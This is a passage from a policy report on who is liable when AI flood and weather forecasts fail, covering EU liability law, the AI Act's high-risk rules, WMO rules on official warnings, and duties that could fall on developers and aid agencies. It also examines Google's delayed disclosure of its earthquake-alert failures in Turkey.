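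It is less certain that a flood forecast is a product at all. Under the directive's preamble, software is a product but information is not. The EU's highest court took a similar view of the old directive in 2021, holding that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A forecasting company would argue that the family relied on information, and the family would reply that the error came from the software that computed the forecast. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* raises the same kind of question about chatbots and social media.

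Another exemption covers free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. According to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*, the exemption ends if the supplier charges for a service or receives personal data in exchange. A university that posts a river model online is therefore probably exempt, but the exemption does not cover a company that builds a paid alert service from the same code.

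The family in the low-income country would probably get none of this protection. The directive covers products supplied on the EU market, and the family used the service elsewhere. Even if they sued a European company in a European court, the judge would usually apply the law of the country where they live, under EU rules on cross-border claims. A claim over an existing service such as Flood Hub could also fail because of timing, unless the version the family used counts as a new product placed on the market after the cut-off date.

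### AI rules that leave forecasting out

The EU planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with negligence claims by letting courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it was likely to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). If judges decide that a forecast is information and not a product, a claimant will have to rely on national negligence law without the directive's rules on evidence and causation.

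The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets duties for providers and users but does not itself compensate victims. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples that show whether forecasting systems count as high-risk.

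| Use of AI | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| General forecasting of floods, wildfires or other disasters | Not high-risk under the rule on emergency services |
| Flood or wildfire data that help a commander position crews in advance, with human confirmation | Listed use, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Wildfire prediction that sends out crews or clearly recommends where to send them | High-risk |
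| Live water levels linked to lock controls to protect road traffic | High-risk if the operator is a designated critical entity |

The Commission looks at what a system is for, not at how much harm a wrong forecast could do. The rule for critical infrastructure covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that it excludes systems that only inform people. The Commission gives agricultural yield forecasting as an example of something that is not a safety component, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

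If a forecasting system were classified as high-risk, Article 10 of the EU AI Act would require its datasets to reflect the geographical setting where people will use it, which matters for regions with little data. A breach of this requirement could also help an injured person in the EU claim compensation, because the EU Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective when it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

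The Act would rarely apply to the family's case even if the Commission changed its guidelines. It covers systems supplied in the EU and foreign systems whose output people use there. It also covers organisations based in the EU that use AI, so a European aid agency might have duties when it uses a high-risk system abroad. A company outside the EU that forecasts floods for people in Africa would generally have no duties under the Act.

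### The case for and against stricter liability

The family would probably bear the whole loss now, although the company knows far more about the model's weaknesses. Stricter liability would shift some of that loss to the company, which is best able to reduce it, and would give the company a reason to test its forecasts in places where failure now costs it nothing. Klein notes the common argument that fear of lawsuits makes professionals careful.

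The main objection to liability is that forecasters would withdraw. The First Circuit raised it in a footnote to *Brown*, asking whether a coast guard official with money for one buoy would place it and risk heavy damages, or place none. Klein reports that lawyers advised the Illinois State Water Survey, a state agency, to stay away from weather predictions because of liability. During the L'Aquila case, international bodies warned that scientists might stop advising governments, according to the Science Media Centre. The incentive to withdraw is easy to see, but these warnings and one example do not show how many forecasts have disappeared.

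Suppose a company's free flood forecasts save a district $3,000 a year in losses but miss floods that cause $1,000 a year in damage. The district is still better off with the forecasts. If the company had to pay for every missed flood, it would lose $1,000 a year in a place where it earns nothing, and would probably leave. If it had to pay only for the misses that reasonable care would have prevented, say $200 a year, it would have less reason to leave and could lower its payments by improving the forecasts. If the company left, places with a good national forecasting service would lose little, but this district might have no other forecast.

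Liability can also distort the forecasts that companies still issue. People are much more likely to sue over a flood that came without warning than over a false alarm. If a company loses 100 in damages for a missed flood and the equivalent of 1 in reputation for a false alarm, it benefits from issuing a warning whenever the chance of a flood exceeds about 1%. A village that should act only when the chance exceeds 25% would then receive many useless warnings.

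Forecasters can use even honest probabilities as an excuse when a forecast fails. Michael Smith, the founder of the forecasting company WeatherData, told Klein that probabilities protect users only if there is a long enough record to check them. Without one, he said, forecasters are just covering themselves. Unmeasured rivers usually lack such a record.

A narrower rule would make companies liable for what they say about a forecast's reliability, not for every forecast that fails. A court could then compare a label such as "verified" with the company's own test results, without deciding how good a flood model ought to be. This follows the distinction in *Brown* between a prediction and a false statement of fact. However, if companies were liable only for weaknesses they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them, so the rule would also have to cover weaknesses that reasonable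 testing would have found.

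## Duties of developers, weather services and aid agencies

Few people harmed by a failed forecast will get to court, so their protection depends mostly on the organisations that produce, check and pass on the forecast. Each controls a different part of the process.

### Who controls what

| Organisation | What it controls | What it knows about local reliability | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
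| Data owner, such as a river agency or insurer | Local measurements | What actually happened | Share its records, or publish a score based on them |
| Model developer | Training, tests and model versions | Errors at measured places elsewhere | Publish scores, archive forecasts, announce changes |
| Platform | Who receives which alert | When each alert went out, and to how many phones | Publish alert counts, show official warnings first |
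| National weather service | Official warnings | Local weather and past floods | Check forecasts and correct them |
| Aid agency | The trigger and the money | Whether floods followed earlier triggers | Publish hits, false alarms and misses |
| Local authority | Sirens, roads and shelters | Where water goes, and what the dam operator is doing | Report water levels and outcomes |

Google is both developer and platform for its flood service, so it has the test results as well as the record of alerts.

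Checking a system's forecasts requires both the developer's records of what it predicted and a river agency's or village's records of what happened. Unless one of them shares its records, nobody can work out whether events forecast at 30% for a river happen about 30% of the time.

An agency that won't publish its gauge readings could still help by comparing them with Google's forecasts and publishing only the resulting score.

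### One official voice

WMO's principle is that warnings meant to protect life and property should come from an official source in each country. Before the latest changes, its *Technical Regulations* (2023) recommended that bodies "designated and mandated by government" issue these warnings.

In October 2025 the World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of WMO's members, added a section on early warning services to WMO's rules. Under it, members "shall" operate such services and designate official providers with clearly defined responsibilities, according to WMO (2026). A country can name more than one provider, for example a weather service for storms and a river agency for floods.

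Countries list these providers in the Register of Alerting Authorities, which WMO developed with the International Telecommunication Union. Each listed body has a code that it puts in its warnings so that an app can confirm who issued them. WMO recommends sending warnings in a standard digital format called the Common Alerting Protocol. Google already shows official alerts in this format on its platforms. In August 2026 WMO was still asking members to name editors for the register and update their entries.

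These rules apply to governments and do not prohibit companies from publishing forecasts. The line between a forecast and a warning is also unclear. A map showing high water on Thursday is a forecast, but a phone notification with the same information looks much like a warning.

### WMO's decisions on AI and private providers

In June 2025 WMO's Executive Council adopted an AI action plan and set up a Joint Advisory Group on AI (WMO, 2025). The council also ordered technical guidelines for using AI in the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS), the network of forecasting centres whose products members share. A pilot study will examine whether new technologies and non-traditional data can improve global river-flood forecasts where capacity is limited.

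The Council received a summary of talks with Google, Microsoft and other providers. According to WMO's *Highlights of OCP-6 on AI* (2025), non-traditional sources can contribute to WIPPS only if they commit to transparency and sustainability. The companies replied that they have to balance openness against protecting their investment.

The October Congress then adopted a call for cooperation on AI that supports open data and open-source tools and affirms the national services as the single official voice (WMO (2025)). An earlier draft, in WMO's *Input to the draft Congress statement* (2025), also urged companies to respect each country's laws on warnings. The call has no means of enforcement. A separate resolution brings AI into WIPPS but recognises that AI still has considerable difficulty with local high-impact weather and hydrological processes (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses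 actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025), and flood warnings depend on predicting both.

Progress slowed in 2026. The WMO secretary-general's summary of the Executive Council's June decisions lists none specifically on AI or private providers (Saulo, 2026, *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)*). About 50 officials and company representatives met alongside the Council and agreed that WMO should set standards for cooperation between the public and private sectors, but they had not yet defined a shared objective (WMO, 2026). Their findings go to the next Congress, in June 2027.

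Funding is also short. Members owed WMO 77.8 million Swiss francs at the end of May 2026, and Saulo warned that putting off AI training opens gaps that take a decade to close (WMO, 2026).

For now, WMO can ask for transparency mainly from companies that want their forecasts in its network. A company that sends alerts directly to phones doesn't need to join the network.

### When an app reaches people first

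If an app warns a town of a flood and the weather service has issued no warning, residents cannot tell whether the service sees no danger or has nobody on duty. The app could help by stating whether the service has assessed the river, as well as whether an official warning is in force.

If the weather service takes six hours to check a forecast before the public sees it, the check takes up 5% of the warning time for a river forecast issued five days ahead, but at least a quarter for a flash flood forecast issued up to 24 hours ahead. A platform could therefore send river forecasts to the weather service first, and send flash flood alerts to the service and the public at the same time.

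Such a check is useful only if the service has information the model lacks. Suppose an app issues 100 alerts and half are right. If the service passes them all on, half of its official warnings are right. Suppose it instead phones observers upstream, and this stops 25 of the 50 false alarms but also 5 of the 50 correct alerts. Then 45 of the remaining 70 warnings are right, or 64%, but the service issues no warning for five floods.

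Many weather services have little means of checking a forecast. Of 62 countries assessed, half have only basic capacity to monitor hazards and 16% have less than that, according to Down To Earth's *‘No one should die for lack of warning’*. When a service relays a forecast it cannot check, people see an official warning that has no more evidence behind it than the app's forecast did. The service could still pass the forecast on, but it should name the source and say that it has not verified the forecast for that river. A regional centre could also test a model on behalf of several countries, which would cost less than each country testing it separately.

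### Free access and dependence

Google, Microsoft and AccuWeather told WMO that they want to work with national services, not compete with them (WMO, 2025). Developers also point out that their tools are free and often have no local alternative. This is a strong argument for publishing a forecast for an unmeasured river if the forecast improves on what residents already know. It does less to justify withholding how often the forecast fails, because people with no other forecast most need that information.

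Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that poorer countries may become consumers of models that they "cannot audit, control, or adapt to their local contexts". They note that only 32 countries host the largest AI data centres, and that a few public centres and technology companies develop nearly all the leading weather models.

The three parts of that warning differ in strength. Adapting a model is already possible at modest cost, as the East African rainfall system shows. Control is a more serious problem, because Google alone decides when its live flood service changes or closes. Auditing depends on local measurements as well as openness, so even a fully open model can't be audited on a river that nobody measures. Mozaffari and colleagues recognise this and call for more investment in observations, which attract far less market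 demand than forecasting products.

They also argue that training favours well-observed regions because most of the data come from there. This is true of river models, which learn only from gauges, but less true of weather models, since ERA5 covers Chad as completely as Germany, though less accurately.

One remedy they propose is to weight forecast errors by population, so that an error over a city counts for more than one over the open ocean. This would give Lagos more weight, but a herding district in the Sahel could count for even less than it does now. Their proposal also mentions vulnerable regions, and protecting such places would require a separate weight for vulnerability.

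Weather services often want tools they can run themselves. ECMWF and the Norwegian and Malawian weather services are testing a model, Bris. Developers train it on large computers in Europe, and Malawi's service can then run it on modest equipment. WMO reports that the pilot has improved forecasts but gives no figures.

Nearing and Cohen report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that the Czech weather service tested Google's river model and found it comparable in quality to locally calibrated conventional models. The service also built a connection to Delft-FEWS, software that many flood agencies already use. But the Czech service has its own river records to check the model against, so its experience offers little guidance to a service that has none.

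Running a model locally lets a weather service decide when to change versions and keep forecasting if the developer stops supporting the model. The service still depends partly on others, because the model is usually trained abroad and each forecast starts from a global analysis that the service cannot produce.

### What three providers already offer

ECMWF, Google and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, which promotes the FuXi weather model, have all made part of their work publicly available. WMO describes the European and Chinese tools.

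| Provider | What others can run | Past forecasts for testing | What users still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | An open-source AI weather model with a viewer, known as "forecast-in-a-box" | 20 years of hindcasts from its physical model | A global analysis to start each forecast |
| Google (rivers) | Open model code, which users can train on similar data | Simulated flows and reforecasts for 1980–2023 | Google's own live forecasts and alerts |
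| Shanghai Academy (FuXi) | An open-source weather model, available since 2023 | Users can run the model on past dates | A global analysis, or the provider's cloud service |

ECMWF's package comes closest to what small weather services ask for. The Shanghai Academy and China's weather service also promote an all-in-one cloud service for countries without modern data centres. The service is easier to use than a downloaded model, but it leaves more control with the provider. Google's code lets an agency build a model like the one behind Flood Hub. The two models will not be identical because their training data are only similar, so testing the agency's model does not fully test the alerts people receive.

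Google's archive of reforecasts shows what a model would have predicted on past dates, which an aid agency needs to know when it sets a trigger. After a disaster, however, investigators need the forecast that people saw, which may have come from a different version of the model or from incomplete weather data. Google could keep and publish that record, which would need little storage. If each number takes four bytes, seven daily flows for each of a million sites take up about 28 megabytes a day, or roughly 10 gigabytes a year. Until Google does this, a weather service could save the forecasts for its own rivers from Google's data feed, which requires an application and is mostly limited to non-commercial use.

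**Scores by country.** Masi and Balestriero have already scored weather models country by country, so it seems practical for developers to do the same. Their scores compare forecasts with ERA5, but a useful table would also show how many local stations or gauges are behind each score and whether the model was trained on them. For some countries the entry would be "no local data", which users also need to know.

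**Notice of changes.** A more accurate model can still disrupt an aid programme designed around the old one. Suppose an agency pays out when the forecast flow reaches 1,000 cubic metres per second. In the old version, the forecast reached that level once in five years and reached 800 once in two years. If a new version raises every flow by 25%, the trigger will fire every two years and the agency will run out of money. The developer should announce the change in advance, run both versions side by side for a time, and run the new one on past dates so that agencies can reset their triggers.

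A large aid agency, unlike a family living beside a river, can bargain with a technology company. It could refuse to tie funding to any forecast whose developer doesn't give notice of changes. It also has a duty to publish a record of the floods that its funding trigger missed, because the developer may never hear of them otherwise.

### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey show that reviews after disasters are the hardest of these duties to leave to goodwill. Android phones sense shaking that has already begun, and Google alerts people further away, who may have seconds before it reaches them. This is a different task from forecasting a flood, so the case doesn't show how accurate Google's flood forecasts are. But in both systems, a private company sends alerts to countries that may have no alternative, and only the company knows how many it sent.

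On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey at 4:17 in the morning, and a second large one followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. Google has two levels of alert. "Take Action" sets off a loud alarm even on a silenced phone, while "Be Aware" is for light shaking and would not wake most people. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* gives these figures:

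| | "Take Action" alerts | "Be Aware" alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, as sent | 469 | About 500,000 |
| Second earthquake, as sent | 8,158 | Just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, simulated later with a revised algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |

About 10 million people within 158 km of the epicentre could have had the stronger alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. They did not get it because the system estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the top of that range underestimated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000.

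In 2023 Google said it had sent alerts to millions of people before the first of that year's earthquakes in Turkey. The BBC's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake* reports that journalists visited three cities and spoke to hundreds of people but found no one who had received an alert. Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well". The number of alerts at each level became public only in July 2025, more than two years after the disaster, around the time Google researchers described the failure in *Science*.

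Google's engineers lengthened the first assessment of each earthquake and excluded phones that pick up too much background shaking. They also stopped alerts from making phones vibrate, because the vibrations would interfere with detecting aftershocks, according to UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*. The new algorithm issued 10 million alerts in a simulation. This is weak evidence that the changes worked, because the simulation used the earthquake that had prompted them.

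Better evidence came from a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, with 99% precision. Most of the evidence about both earthquakes still comes from Google's own researchers and their collaborators. The BBC asked how the system had performed in Myanmar's 2025 earthquake but had received no answer by the time it published.

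Google says that every earthquake warning system struggles with very large events, and that its own is meant to supplement national systems. Both points are fair, but neither explains why Google took two years to publish a count it could have taken from its own records. During that time, governments deciding whether to build their own systems had a misleading account of Google's. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, asked the BBC whether some places might decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to".

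A missed flood could stay hidden for longer. Seismometers around the world recorded the Turkish earthquake, but a flood on an unmeasured river may leave no record outside the villages it reached. A reasonable rule would require the platform to publish, within about three months of any major disaster in its coverage area, what the model forecast, when the platform sent alerts and how many it sent at each level. The weather service or local authority could then add what happened on the ground. Aid agencies already do something similar. For example, the Red Cross reported on its Uganda flood trigger the following year and included the false alarms.

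### Local power to suspend alerts

A local official may know that an alert is wrong, for example because a dam operator is holding the water back. But few residents will hear the official's correction if the platform keeps sending the alert. This is the best argument for letting the official provider in each country suspend a company's alerts there. WMO's register already lists these providers.

Officials can be wrong too, as the false reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake showed, and some may want to avoid alarming voters or tourists. A weather service with few staff might suspend every alert to avoid answering for them.

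Platforms could limit these risks by letting officials suspend phone alerts but not remove the forecast from the map. The map would show who had suspended the alerts and why, and the suspension would end after a day unless the official renewed it. If a flood came without an alert, the record would show whether the forecast had missed it or an official had suspended the alert.
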